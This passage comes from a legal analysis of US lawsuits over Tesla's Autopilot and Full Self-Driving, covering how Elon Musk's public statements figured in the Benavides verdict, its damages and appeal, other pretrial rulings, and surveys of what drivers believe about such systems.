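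Tesla had a stronger argument about braking. It told the jury that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash at that speed with the driver's foot on the accelerator. In the opening statement, its lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name one, and Tesla said they never tried. The car had detected the Tahoe only through a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the brakes. Consumers do not usually expect a car to do something no car can do, and Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made.

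An executive's statements can weaken that defense, because a company that tells the public its cars are far ahead of everyone else's invites people to expect more than the industry norm. But the plaintiffs would still have had to persuade the jury that Tesla's claims were specific enough to create an expectation about obstacles outside the lane. The other two features existed in 2019 but were rare. By Tesla's count, of the more than 70 models that offered some form of driver assistance, one used geofencing for it and four used cameras to monitor drivers.

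### The ruling on punitive damages

According to Tesla, Bloom ruled after the evidence closed that the plaintiffs could not use Musk's statements to prove that the company deserved punishment. McGee had never heard them, so they had not caused the crash and lacked a sufficient connection to the plaintiffs' injuries.

Tesla had an interest in describing this ruling favorably, but there are reasons to believe the core of its account. It was writing to the judge who had made the ruling only weeks earlier and would have noticed a fabrication. The reasoning also matches Bloom's pretrial order of June 30, which cited the US Supreme Court's rule that punitive damages must be based on the conduct that injured the plaintiff and may not punish a company merely for being "unsavory." She did not exclude any evidence on that ground then, because Tesla had not identified any that lacked the required connection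 to that conduct.

The ruling removed one of the reasons Bloom had given at summary judgment for letting the jury consider punitive damages. Tesla said the plaintiffs had lost two others. Bloom had excluded the NTSB's conclusions from the trial, and had ruled that Tesla's handling of the crash data was irrelevant to punitive damages because it happened after the crash. The remaining reasons were how Tesla had developed Autopilot and how it had responded to earlier accidents.

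So Musk's statements could not justify punishment, because McGee had not heard them, but they could still help show what consumers expected. The distinction makes sense for promotional claims, which injure people by changing what someone does. It makes less sense when an executive's words are evidence of what the company knew. The plaintiffs had also cited 2016 statements by Musk as proof that Tesla knew some drivers ignored its warnings. If a company knows of a danger and sells the product unchanged, it can injure people who never heard the executive talk about the danger. Tesla's summary of the ruling does not separate the use of statements as promotion from their use as evidence of knowledge.

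The closing argument shows how hard it is to limit evidence to one purpose. If Tesla's account is right, the plaintiffs asked for punitive damages that would change what the company says, after Bloom had ruled that those statements could not support punitive damages. Jurors who had just heard Musk's statements for a permitted purpose would have had to disregard them when considering punishment.

### The verdict and the arithmetic

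The jury returned its verdict on August 1, 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. It found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla owes only its share of the compensatory damages, but all of the punitive damages.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Benavides Leon's death, larger award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
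| Benavides Leon's death, smaller award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

News reports round the total to $243 million. More than four-fifths of it is punitive, so the ruling about what Musk's statements could prove concerned most of the award. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

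The verdict does not show how much Musk's words contributed to the finding of liability. Florida also allows a jury to find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer. Jurors could have found such a defect in Tesla's geofencing or driver monitoring without considering anything Musk said. They could also have decided that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla argued that no one could determine the basis of the verdict, and that it should get a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories lacked sufficient evidence.

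The jury had also heard damaging evidence that did not involve Musk. Bloom admitted evidence of earlier Autopilot accidents, though she told jurors to use it only to decide what Tesla knew. The plaintiffs argued at length that Tesla had hidden data from McGee's car. According to Tesla's motion, their main liability expert, Mary Cummings, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a data cover-up. Cummings was not a juror, and Bloom had ruled that the data issue could not support punitive damages either, but Cummings did not give Musk's statements as the main explanation.

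### The California trials that Tesla won

Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023. Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a curb while on Autopilot. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely and awarded her nothing. *Molander v. Tesla* concerned a Model 3 that left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and injuring his two passengers. In October, a Riverside County jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three.

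The *Molander* jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect, meaning no departure from Tesla's intended design. A chief executive's public claims have little to do with that question but matter much more under the consumer expectations test. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had lost their manufacturing claim before trial, so the jury focused on Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings.

*Hsu* is closer to *Benavides* because the jury considered whether Autopilot had performed safely. But Hsu was the driver, and Tesla could argue that it had told her to pay attention. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to any instructions on a Tesla touchscreen. The crashes also differed greatly in severity. Tesla's victories in California and its loss in Florida therefore do not show how much Musk's claims influenced the jurors. Electrek (2026) described the *Benavides*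 verdict as the first major win for plaintiffs in a wrongful death case over Autopilot.

### Tesla's objections to the statements

Tesla argued after the trial that statements McGee had never heard were irrelevant. That is a good argument against a misrepresentation claim, on which Tesla had already won. It is weaker under the consumer expectations test, though Tesla could still say that the plaintiffs had not connected Musk's statements to what consumers in general believed. Tesla complained that they offered no evidence that ordinary buyers had acted on the statements or taken them to mean that the car had the disputed features. It said the only consumer evidence came from McGee, who knew he had to watch the road.

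If Tesla described the evidence correctly, this was a gap in the plaintiffs' case. Many people probably heard a chief executive this famous, but they may not all have drawn the same conclusion. A survey of owners would have been more direct evidence. Still, jurors are consumers too, and the law allows them to consider how a company presents its product when they infer what ordinary people would expect of it.

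Tesla also argued that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause of the crash. His hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds before the impact and his foot was on the accelerator, so Tesla argued that he was driving the car himself. The plaintiffs' experts made concessions that helped Tesla. Cummings, for example, acknowledged in her deposition that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone if his car had lacked Autopilot.

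The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and that he felt able to reach for the phone because he trusted the car to keep its lane and avoid obstacles. His testimony about parked cars and his habit of restarting Autopilot after it had locked him out both support this. The jury evidently accepted some version of the argument, but still assigned him two-thirds of the blame. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that McGee's trust came from Musk, because they alleged that the car's design or its warnings caused the crash. Musk's statements were evidence of the standard that the car had to meet.

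Tesla's broadest objection was that liability based on forward-looking statements would discourage companies from making "visionary projections" about new technology. The limit Bloom set before trial largely addresses this concern in principle, because it let Tesla object to statements that were clearly about the future. An executive who says "we hope to do this in two years" has more protection than one who says the car does it now. But that protection depends on whether the judge enforces the limit when lawyers quote fragments of long interviews, and Tesla said Bloom did not enforce it.

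A legal rule that makes executives careful about describing what a product can do now is not clearly harmful, especially when customers' lives may depend on the description. It would be worse if companies also stopped explaining their plans or discussing risks in public because plaintiffs might quote them.

### The ruling that upheld the verdict

Bloom denied Tesla's motion in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The arguments she rejected included Tesla's claim that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury.

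The decision shows that Bloom upheld the verdict after hearing Tesla's complaints about how the plaintiffs had used Musk's statements. It is weaker evidence that the statements were important to the outcome. A judge who upholds a verdict asks whether the evidence as a whole was sufficient and whether any errors were serious enough to require a new trial, but she does not have to decide which evidence persuaded the jury.

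By then, another of Tesla's complaints looked weaker. In August, the company had called the evidence about its crash data a "sideshow" and pointed out that Bloom had found no bad faith. But in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. This undermines Tesla's suggestion that the plaintiffs made up the issue to inflame the jury, though it does not make the data relevant to how Autopilot performed.

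### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, lists the case as pending. The verdict stands until the court rules, but Bloom's decisions to admit Musk's statements do not bind other judges. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warned soon after the trial that the award might be overturned or reduced on appeal.

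On July 9, 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argued on behalf of four business groups that the verdict would punish companies for introducing safety features that reckless drivers misuse. It also cited a technology website's guide to the levels of automation to argue that people knew in 2019 that they had to supervise systems like Autopilot. A careful guide is evidence of what consumers could have learned, but so are the statements of Musk, a chief executive with a far larger audience. A jury normally decides which did more to shape what people expected.

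If the Eleventh Circuit finds that Bloom should have excluded the statements, Tesla must still show that the error probably had a substantial influence on the verdict to get a new trial. By Tesla's account, the plaintiffs' lawyers began their closing argument with the statements, which suggests they thought the statements mattered. The plaintiffs can respond that the jury had plenty of other evidence about Autopilot's design, and that a jury swayed by dislike of Musk would be unlikely to put two-thirds of the blame on McGee.

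The punitive award may be more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and noted that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Tesla has argued that Florida law bars punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards, and says its 2019 Model S met them.

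Even if punitive damages are allowed, the amount is in dispute. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation awarded, and the parties disagree about whether to multiply the full $129 million or only Tesla's share. The first method gives a limit of $387 million, well above the punitive award. The second gives $127.71 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to use the smaller figure if it does not overturn the punitive award.

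Tesla argues for a larger cut, saying that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation it owes. That would leave a total of about $85 million, still more than the settlement Tesla refused. The Eleventh Circuit could make any of these reductions without deciding whether a jury should have heard Musk's statements, so it could cut the award sharply and still leave in place their use as evidence of what consumers expect.

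## Rulings before trial in other suits by crash victims and buyers

Judges in four other suits against Tesla have ruled before trial on Musk's public statements or on claims that depended on them. Much of the disagreement was about how closely a statement must connect to the person suing over it. In *Banner*, the driver's widow cited the statements as a reason to punish Tesla. In *Maldonado*, the victim was in another vehicle, and his family sued over what the Tesla driver had believed. In *Mendoza*, the driver was dead, and his family had not said which of Musk's claims he had heard. In the fourth suit, a buyer wanted to represent thousands of others who might not have seen the claims he saw.

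### Banner v. Tesla

Jeremy Banner, a software engineer, died in Palm Beach County, Florida, in March 2019, a month before the crash in *Benavides*. Kuntz (2025) described the collision in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, an opinion for Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. About ten seconds before the impact, Banner turned on Autosteer and set the cruise control to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit. A semi-trailer truck, whose driver had allegedly run a stop sign, turned left across the highway. Neither Autopilot nor Banner braked, and the car detected no input on the steering wheel in the last eight seconds. His Model 3 went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

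His widow, Kim Banner, sued on behalf of his estate. In Florida, a plaintiff must get the judge's permission to seek punitive damages by showing evidence that could support them. The estate cited earlier crashes and warnings from federal agencies as evidence that Tesla knew Autopilot did not reliably avoid obstacles. It also alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled the public, including Banner, to gain market share and avoid bankruptcy.

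Judge Reid Scott gave permission in November 2023, and in the same 23-page ruling, according to AP, he refused to end the suit at summary judgment. Scott found evidence that Tesla's marketing had "painted the products as autonomous" and that Musk's public statements "had a significant effect on the belief about the capabilities of the products," according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He also called the crash "eerily similar" to the one that killed Joshua Brown in 2016, when Autopilot failed to detect a crossing truck.

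The Brown crash is evidence that Tesla knew of a specific danger. Musk's statements help explain why drivers might trust Autopilot in that situation. Together they support a stronger argument for punishment than either does alone, because a company that knows its system can miss a crossing truck has more reason to correct the public's impression when its chief executive praises the system. Scott also let the widow argue that the warnings in Tesla's manuals and on-screen agreement were inadequate.

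On February 26, 2025, the appeals court reversed the ruling that let the estate seek punitive damages. Kuntz held that punitive damages in Florida require negligence serious enough to support a manslaughter conviction. He relied on a 1986 Florida Supreme Court decision that threw out a $3 million punitive award against Chrysler. In that case, a rear-end collision made a car's fuel tank explode, killing a woman in the back seat. Under that standard, the estate had to show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that its driver-assistance features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury."

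Kuntz concluded that the evidence was insufficient because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards, and because Tesla had followed industry practice by repeatedly warning against misuse. In the manual, Tesla told owners that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect every object, especially above 50 miles per hour. Before first using Autosteer, Banner had to accept a message that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and was designed for highways without cross traffic. Tesla also noted that he had declined to buy its Full Self-Driving option, which is some evidence that he knew his car could not drive itself.

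The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Musk could have led many people to overestimate Autopilot, as Scott found, even if Tesla had no reason to think the system was likely to kill anyone. A warning can be too weak to inform drivers properly and still show that the company was not indifferent to their safety. The appeals court left the claim for compensation intact, and the suit, on hold during the appeal, could now proceed, according to *Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner*.

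Scott's and Kuntz's rulings are harder to reconcile on advertising. One of Scott's reasons for allowing punitive damages was that Tesla had misrepresented the technology in its advertising. Kuntz wrote that the law could not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist." He did not explain why Scott was wrong about the advertising, and his analysis did not discuss Musk's statements. Some of the missing technology did exist. Scott had also faulted Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable highways and not using a camera to monitor drivers, and by Tesla's own count in *Benavides*, a few cars had such features in 2019.

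Perhaps Kuntz thought the statements could not matter when the required level of blame was so high. If a carmaker meets industry standards and reminds drivers to stay alert every time they turn the system on, it is hard to equate the company with someone guilty of manslaughter over its chief executive's overly optimistic interviews. The estate could answer that the interviews gave drivers a reason to ignore the reminders.

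Tesla's lawyers claimed more than the opinion supports. Quinn Emanuel's *Appellate Victory on Tesla's Autopilot Technology* (2025) says Scott allowed punitive damages on the basis of "aspirational statements" about Autopilot's future that "have since proven true." Kuntz did not decide whether the statements were aspirational or true, and most of Scott's reasons concerned the car's design and warnings.

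The result was not unusual for Florida. Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends companies, reports in *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025) that plaintiffs often seek punitive damages by repeating their ordinary product claims and adding that the manufacturer knew of the danger. It says the state's appeals courts have recently held such claims to a high standard. But Judge Bloom let a federal jury consider punitive damages in *Benavides* four months after Kuntz's opinion.

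### Maldonado v. Tesla and the other driver's reliance

Fifteen-year-old Jovani Maldonado was riding in his father's Ford on a California freeway in August 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit it from behind. The impact threw him from the vehicle and killed him. His family argued that Musk had misled the Tesla's driver, without needing to argue that he had misled Jovani.

In a ruling finalized on March 27, 2025, Judge Rebekah Evenson of the Alameda County Superior Court let the family take this fraud claim and a claim for punitive damages to trial. She found that a jury could reasonably decide whether the Tesla driver had relied on false claims by the company and Musk, according to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, an announcement by the family's law firm, Singleton Schreiber.

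The family would have had to prove that Musk or Tesla made a claim about Autopilot knowing it was false, that the driver heard the claim and believed the car could drive itself, and that this belief led the driver to pay too little attention to the road, causing the car to hit the Ford. This theory still requires reliance, but by the driver rather than the person who was hurt.

There is a good argument for allowing such claims. It makes sense to ask what the buyer believed when a false statement has wasted the buyer's money, but a false statement about a car's safety can also injure people who never considered buying one, and they cannot protect themselves by being skeptical of the carmaker's chief executive. The argument against allowing them is that a company could owe damages to anyone a misinformed customer injures. Bloom rejected a similar theory in *Benavides* three months later, under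 Florida law.

The evidence differed too. In *Benavides*, Bloom found no evidence that the driver had heard Musk's statements about his car, whereas Evenson apparently saw enough evidence of reliance for a jury to consider. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge from the announcement, which quotes only fragments of her ruling and does not identify the statements the driver had heard. Singleton Schreiber, which had an interest in making the ruling sound important, called it the first in an Autopilot case to send both misrepresentation claims and punitive damages to trial. Scott had allowed punitive damages in *Banner* in 2023, but the appeals court had reversed him a month before Evenson's ruling.

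The trial date moved from August to October 2025. In September, about a month before the trial and weeks after the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla settled on confidential terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether Musk had misled the driver. The *Benavides* verdict may have made Tesla more willing to settle, but the company had already settled several other suits over fatal crashes.

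### Mendoza v. Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

At about 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving his 2014 Model S on a California interstate with Autopilot on. The car hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour while the truck was blocking lanes at the scene of an earlier accident. He died, and his brother was seriously injured. The truck's emergency lights were on, and data from the car reportedly showed that he had kept contact with the steering wheel, according to Carscoops.

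His family claimed that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do and concealed its limits. In a pleading-stage ruling on May 16, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the misrepresentation claims continue and dismissed the concealment claim.

The family had alleged many misleading statements by Musk, and Chhabria agreed that several could support a claim. But they had connected only the name "Autopilot" to Mendoza himself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the name was plausibly misleading, partly because the family alleged that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked the company to change it. Reliance on a name is easier to allege than reliance on an interview, since anyone who buys or uses the feature will almost certainly have seen the name. The family would still have had to prove that the name affected what Mendoza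 did.

The concealment claim failed because a company generally has no duty to volunteer information. One exception is a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but misleading without more context. If Tesla had told Mendoza a half-truth about Autopilot, it might have had to tell him the rest. But the family argued that the name was a lie, which supported their misrepresentation claim but did not create a duty to add context.

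In 2020, Musk said Tesla's statistics showed that driving with Autopilot was safer than driving without it. That statement might have supported the family's claim better, because it could be accurate about the raw numbers and still mislead people if, for example, drivers mostly used Autopilot on safer roads. However, the family had not alleged that Mendoza heard it. Chhabria let them try again but doubted that they needed the claim, because it overlapped so much with misrepresentation.

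Chhabria required the family to show that the driver had relied on each of Musk's statements they meant to use. This would have been hard because the driver was dead and could not testify about what he had watched or believed. His family would have needed other evidence, such as his messages, his viewing history or conversations they remembered.

Tesla settled the case in September 2026 on confidential terms. The trial, due to start on October 26, would have put Musk's claims about Autopilot before jurors, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

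### The buyers' lawsuit

Buyers can sue even if they never crash, because they claim Tesla did not deliver what they paid for. In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio bought two optional software packages for his new Model S, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). He paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, which included features such as automatic parking, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving, which still requires constant supervision despite its name. He and four others sued in September 2022, and the court combined their cases.

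LoSavio said that two claims Musk made at a press conference in October 2016 had persuaded him. The "hardware statement" was that every new Tesla already had the equipment it needed to drive itself, which Musk described as "literally meaning hardware capable of full self-driving for driver-less capability." The "cross-country statement" was that by the end of 2017, Tesla would demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch."

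On May 15, 2024, Judge Rita Lin let LoSavio sue for fraud and negligence over both statements, and under California's consumer protection laws. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024) noted that she did not decide whether the statements were false. According to Transport Topics' *Judge: Tesla Must Face Suit Alleging Buyers Were Misled*, she wrote that if Tesla had meant its hardware was enough for high or full automation, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity."

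The judge dismissed the claims that Tesla had broken its warranties because LoSavio had not adequately shown that the cars were unfit, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024). The distinction between warranty and fraud is sensible, since a car that never becomes self-driving can still work well as a car. Fraud law better suits the complaint that a false promise made someone pay extra.

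Lin also dismissed a claim based on Tesla's video of a car driving itself, apparently the "Paint it Black" commercial at issue in *Benavides*. LoSavio had not alleged that the video's description of the drive was false, because the car had been driving itself, although allegedly not well. The video also did not promise self-driving by any particular date. A year later, Chhabria, a judge of the same court, listed what seems to be the same video among the statements that could support a claim in *Mendoza*, although the two complaints may have described it differently.

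### Class-wide exposure

LoSavio then asked to represent other buyers in a class action. A court can allow this if the questions buyers share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Reliance usually differs, since one buyer may have studied Tesla's website while another took a friend's advice. But if a company made the same important false claim to everyone in the class, California law lets a court infer that they relied on it.

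LoSavio therefore had to prove class-wide exposure, which Lin took to mean that almost every class member had encountered the claim. A claim on a product's label usually meets this requirement because every buyer gets the label. A massive advertising campaign can also meet it. In August 2025, Lin found that LoSavio had shown class-wide exposure to the hardware statement but not to the cross-country statement.

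Lin's reasoning about the hardware statement depended on how Tesla sells cars. The company has no independent dealers and does not buy traditional advertising, so its website is the main place for buyers to learn what Full Self-Driving does. The hardware statement was on the site's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024, and at times on the pages for the Model S and Model X. Lin compared the page to a product label and inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would read Tesla's description of it first.

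Tesla responded with web traffic data showing that only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019 visited the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors were not buying Full Self-Driving, so the figures did not show what share of Full Self-Driving buyers had seen the page. The data also left out visitors who used ad blockers and people who saw the statement on the pages for individual models.

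This was a reasonable answer to Tesla's figures, but it did not prove that nearly all the buyers had read the page. They could order the software without opening it, whereas a label comes with every product. A survey of buyers, or records of which pages they visited before paying, would have been better evidence.

The evidence that class members had seen the cross-country statement was much weaker. Musk had made versions of it only four times, once at the press conference and three times on Twitter, and there was no evidence that it had ever been on Tesla's website. His account had more than 200 million followers by the time of Lin's ruling, but his 2017 post had drawn only about 300 engagements, such as likes and replies, and his 2019 post about 2,000. Many people read posts without responding, so these numbers do not measure how many saw the claim. LoSavio had the burden of proving that,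 however, and his marketing expert gave no figures for views or news coverage. Lin held that occasional social media posts by a famous person cannot establish class-wide exposure without evidence of how many people they reached.

Musk had announced the hardware statement at a high-profile event, and Tesla had repeated it in a blog post, a newsletter and a call with investors. But Lin held that these channels were not enough to establish exposure during periods when the statement was not on Tesla's website. She therefore limited the class to Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving between October 20, 2016, and July 31, 2024, and whom Tesla could not force into private arbitration.

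Musk's role mattered more to whether the statement was material, meaning important to a reasonable buyer. LoSavio's marketing expert said people would take the statement seriously partly because Musk was Tesla's chief executive and an industry leader. Judge Lin accepted the opinion even though the expert had not surveyed consumers, and she gave little weight to a few customers who had dismissed the statement as puffery. But she excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because the expert had not explained why the promise of a self-driving car would matter to someone paying for automatic parking.

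Tesla argued that its disclaimers had corrected any misunderstanding. It had said on its website that self-driving would depend on software validation and regulatory approval, and in its manuals that the current system only assisted the driver. Lin found both disclaimers consistent with the hardware statement, because a buyer could know that the car did not drive itself yet and still believe that it had all the equipment it needed. She added that the line about regulators might have helped mislead people. LoSavio had evidence that Tesla had never applied for the California approval it needed, so buyers may have blamed regulators for a delay that was actually technical.

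A later statement by Musk may be more useful to LoSavio than the original announcement. On a 2024 earnings call, Musk said Tesla was "going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer" for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. Hardware 3 was newer than the equipment in LoSavio's car, so a jury could take the remark as evidence that cars sold with either version lacked the hardware they needed. The hearsay rule would not exclude the remark because Musk was speaking for Tesla.

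Lin described the remark, but she had to decide only whether the same evidence could establish the truth or falsity of the hardware statement for the whole class, even though class members' cars had different hardware. She found that it could, because LoSavio's engineering expert had testified that all the hardware versions had sensors that worked poorly in bad weather.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

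Tesla got permission to appeal before trial, and Lin put the case on hold on January 5, 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). In its brief, Tesla argued that LoSavio had too little evidence that buyers had seen the hardware statement (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim*, 2026). LoSavio replied in April that the evidence was enough to infer that buyers had seen it.

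On October 16, 2026, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the class certification. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they held the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The plaintiffs' lawyers responded that the judges had not fully appreciated how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing.

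The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Much may depend on how many buyers must have seen the statement. Lin had asked whether almost every buyer had seen it. The panel objected that there was no proof that all of them had, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. A requirement that every buyer saw the claim would be very hard to meet unless the claim was printed on the product or shown during checkout.

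Unless the full court intervenes, the decision makes it harder for groups of buyers to sue over what a chief executive says. If a statement that spent eight years on the company's own website is not enough, a few interviews and posts rarely will be, even from someone as famous as Musk. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will hire a lawyer over a few thousand dollars. LoSavio's own suit remains pending. A related suit over the hardware statement began in June 2026 with a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that cites archived copies of Tesla's website. No court has yet tested its allegations.

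### What a ruling before trial establishes

None of these judges decided whether Musk's statements were false. Kuntz ruled for Tesla without finding that Musk had described Autopilot accurately, and the Ninth Circuit did so without finding that Tesla's cars had the hardware to drive themselves.

Class certification is a partial exception, because the plaintiff must prove that the case meets the requirements for a class. Lin therefore made a finding of fact when she concluded that almost all the buyers had seen the hardware statement. The finding did not address whether the statement was true, and it was not upheld on appeal.

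How much a pretrial ruling influences later cases depends on the court that issued it. Other judges may find Chhabria's view of the name "Autopilot" persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Florida's state trial judges generally must follow Kuntz's opinion unless another of the state's appeals courts disagrees. A future plaintiff there who wants punitive damages will need better evidence of what the company knew, even if its chief executive made bold claims.

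These rulings can also affect what a case is worth. Tesla settled *Maldonado* and *Mendoza* shortly before trial, after judges had refused to dismiss the misrepresentation claims. A company in that position risks a large verdict and the publicity of a trial about its chief executive's honesty. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what Tesla paid was to avoid a verdict on Musk's statements rather than on the car.

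## Surveys and experiments on what the public believes

The judges in the Tesla cases had to consider what ordinary consumers would expect or reasonable buyers would believe, often with little data. Researchers have measured some of what drivers believe about systems like Autopilot, but the main studies concern the systems' names and descriptions rather than executives' remarks about them.

### What drivers infer from a name

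The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by phone in 2018. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported that each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. The interviewers gave the systems' names but did not say which carmakers sold them or how they worked.

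According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, such as Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, the figure was 33% or lower. Only 6% thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, and 3% with the others.

Drivers heard randomly chosen names, so the gap of at least 15 points is good evidence that the name affects what they expect. But many had probably heard of Autopilot by 2018, from the news or from Musk, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as the name itself. A name can also make a system sound less capable than it is. Cadillac's Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving, yet at most a third of the drivers who heard its name thought that was safe.

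Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" or of people who had used Autopilot. This is true, since few of the drivers surveyed had used a Level 2 system. A survey of owners would be more useful in a case about how an owner drove. But non-owners are a sensible group to survey in a false advertising case, because most people deciding whether to pay for Autopilot have never used it.

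A more recent survey comes from Britain, where the government was considering which marketing terms to reserve for cars that really drive themselves. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, surveyed online in March 2025.

| Name | Thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel | Did not know | Knew drivers could not sleep or drink alcohol |
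|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autopilot | 35% | 30% | 81% |
| Full Self-Driving | 32% | 29% | 73% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 22% | 29% | 75% |
| Co-pilot | 22% | 31% | 76% |

As in the American survey, most people knew that they could not sleep behind the wheel. They were much less sure whether they had to keep their hands on it. Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" reduced the share who got the hands question wrong by 10 percentage points, but more than a fifth still did.

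### What users believe

Tesla's reply to IIHS implies that people who use Autopilot understand it better than the general public does. The evidence for this is weak. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 regular users of three systems in 2021. Among Autopilot users, 42% said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road. Only 3% thought texting was safe while driving without Autopilot, but 32% thought it was safe with Autopilot on. Most of them (84%) said the car had at some point told them to look at the road or hold the wheel.

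The same survey suggests that a name is only part of the explanation. Super Cruise users were even more trusting than Autopilot users, and 53% of them were comfortable not watching the road, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise's hands-free design and its advertising may both have encouraged this. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. The owners also differed in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Mueller and colleagues acknowledged that their data cannot separate the effects of the drivers from those of the systems.

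In Britain, Moss and colleagues found that 43% of people who had driven with some form of driver assistance thought Autopilot allowed them to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 29% of those who had not. Among people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 55% made this error, compared with 18% of those who had never heard of them. Streetsblog SF (2021) described an older American survey in which 37% of drivers understood what an autonomous car could do, but only 32% of Tesla owners did.

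Drivers may become overconfident through using a semi-autonomous system. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), many drivers said they became more comfortable as the system handled more situations, and one said, "It drives better than a human." Musk had made much the same claim in 2016, but this driver was describing how the car behaved. So a plaintiff who proves that an owner held such a belief still has to show that it came from the company's statements.

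CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 8,000 US consumers, nearly half of whom thought Full Self-Driving should be illegal. Tesla could cite this as evidence that the public is skeptical of its claims and has not been fooled by them. But the answer shows little about what respondents think the driver must do, since someone might want to ban the system because he believes the car drives itself.

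### Experiments with names and descriptions

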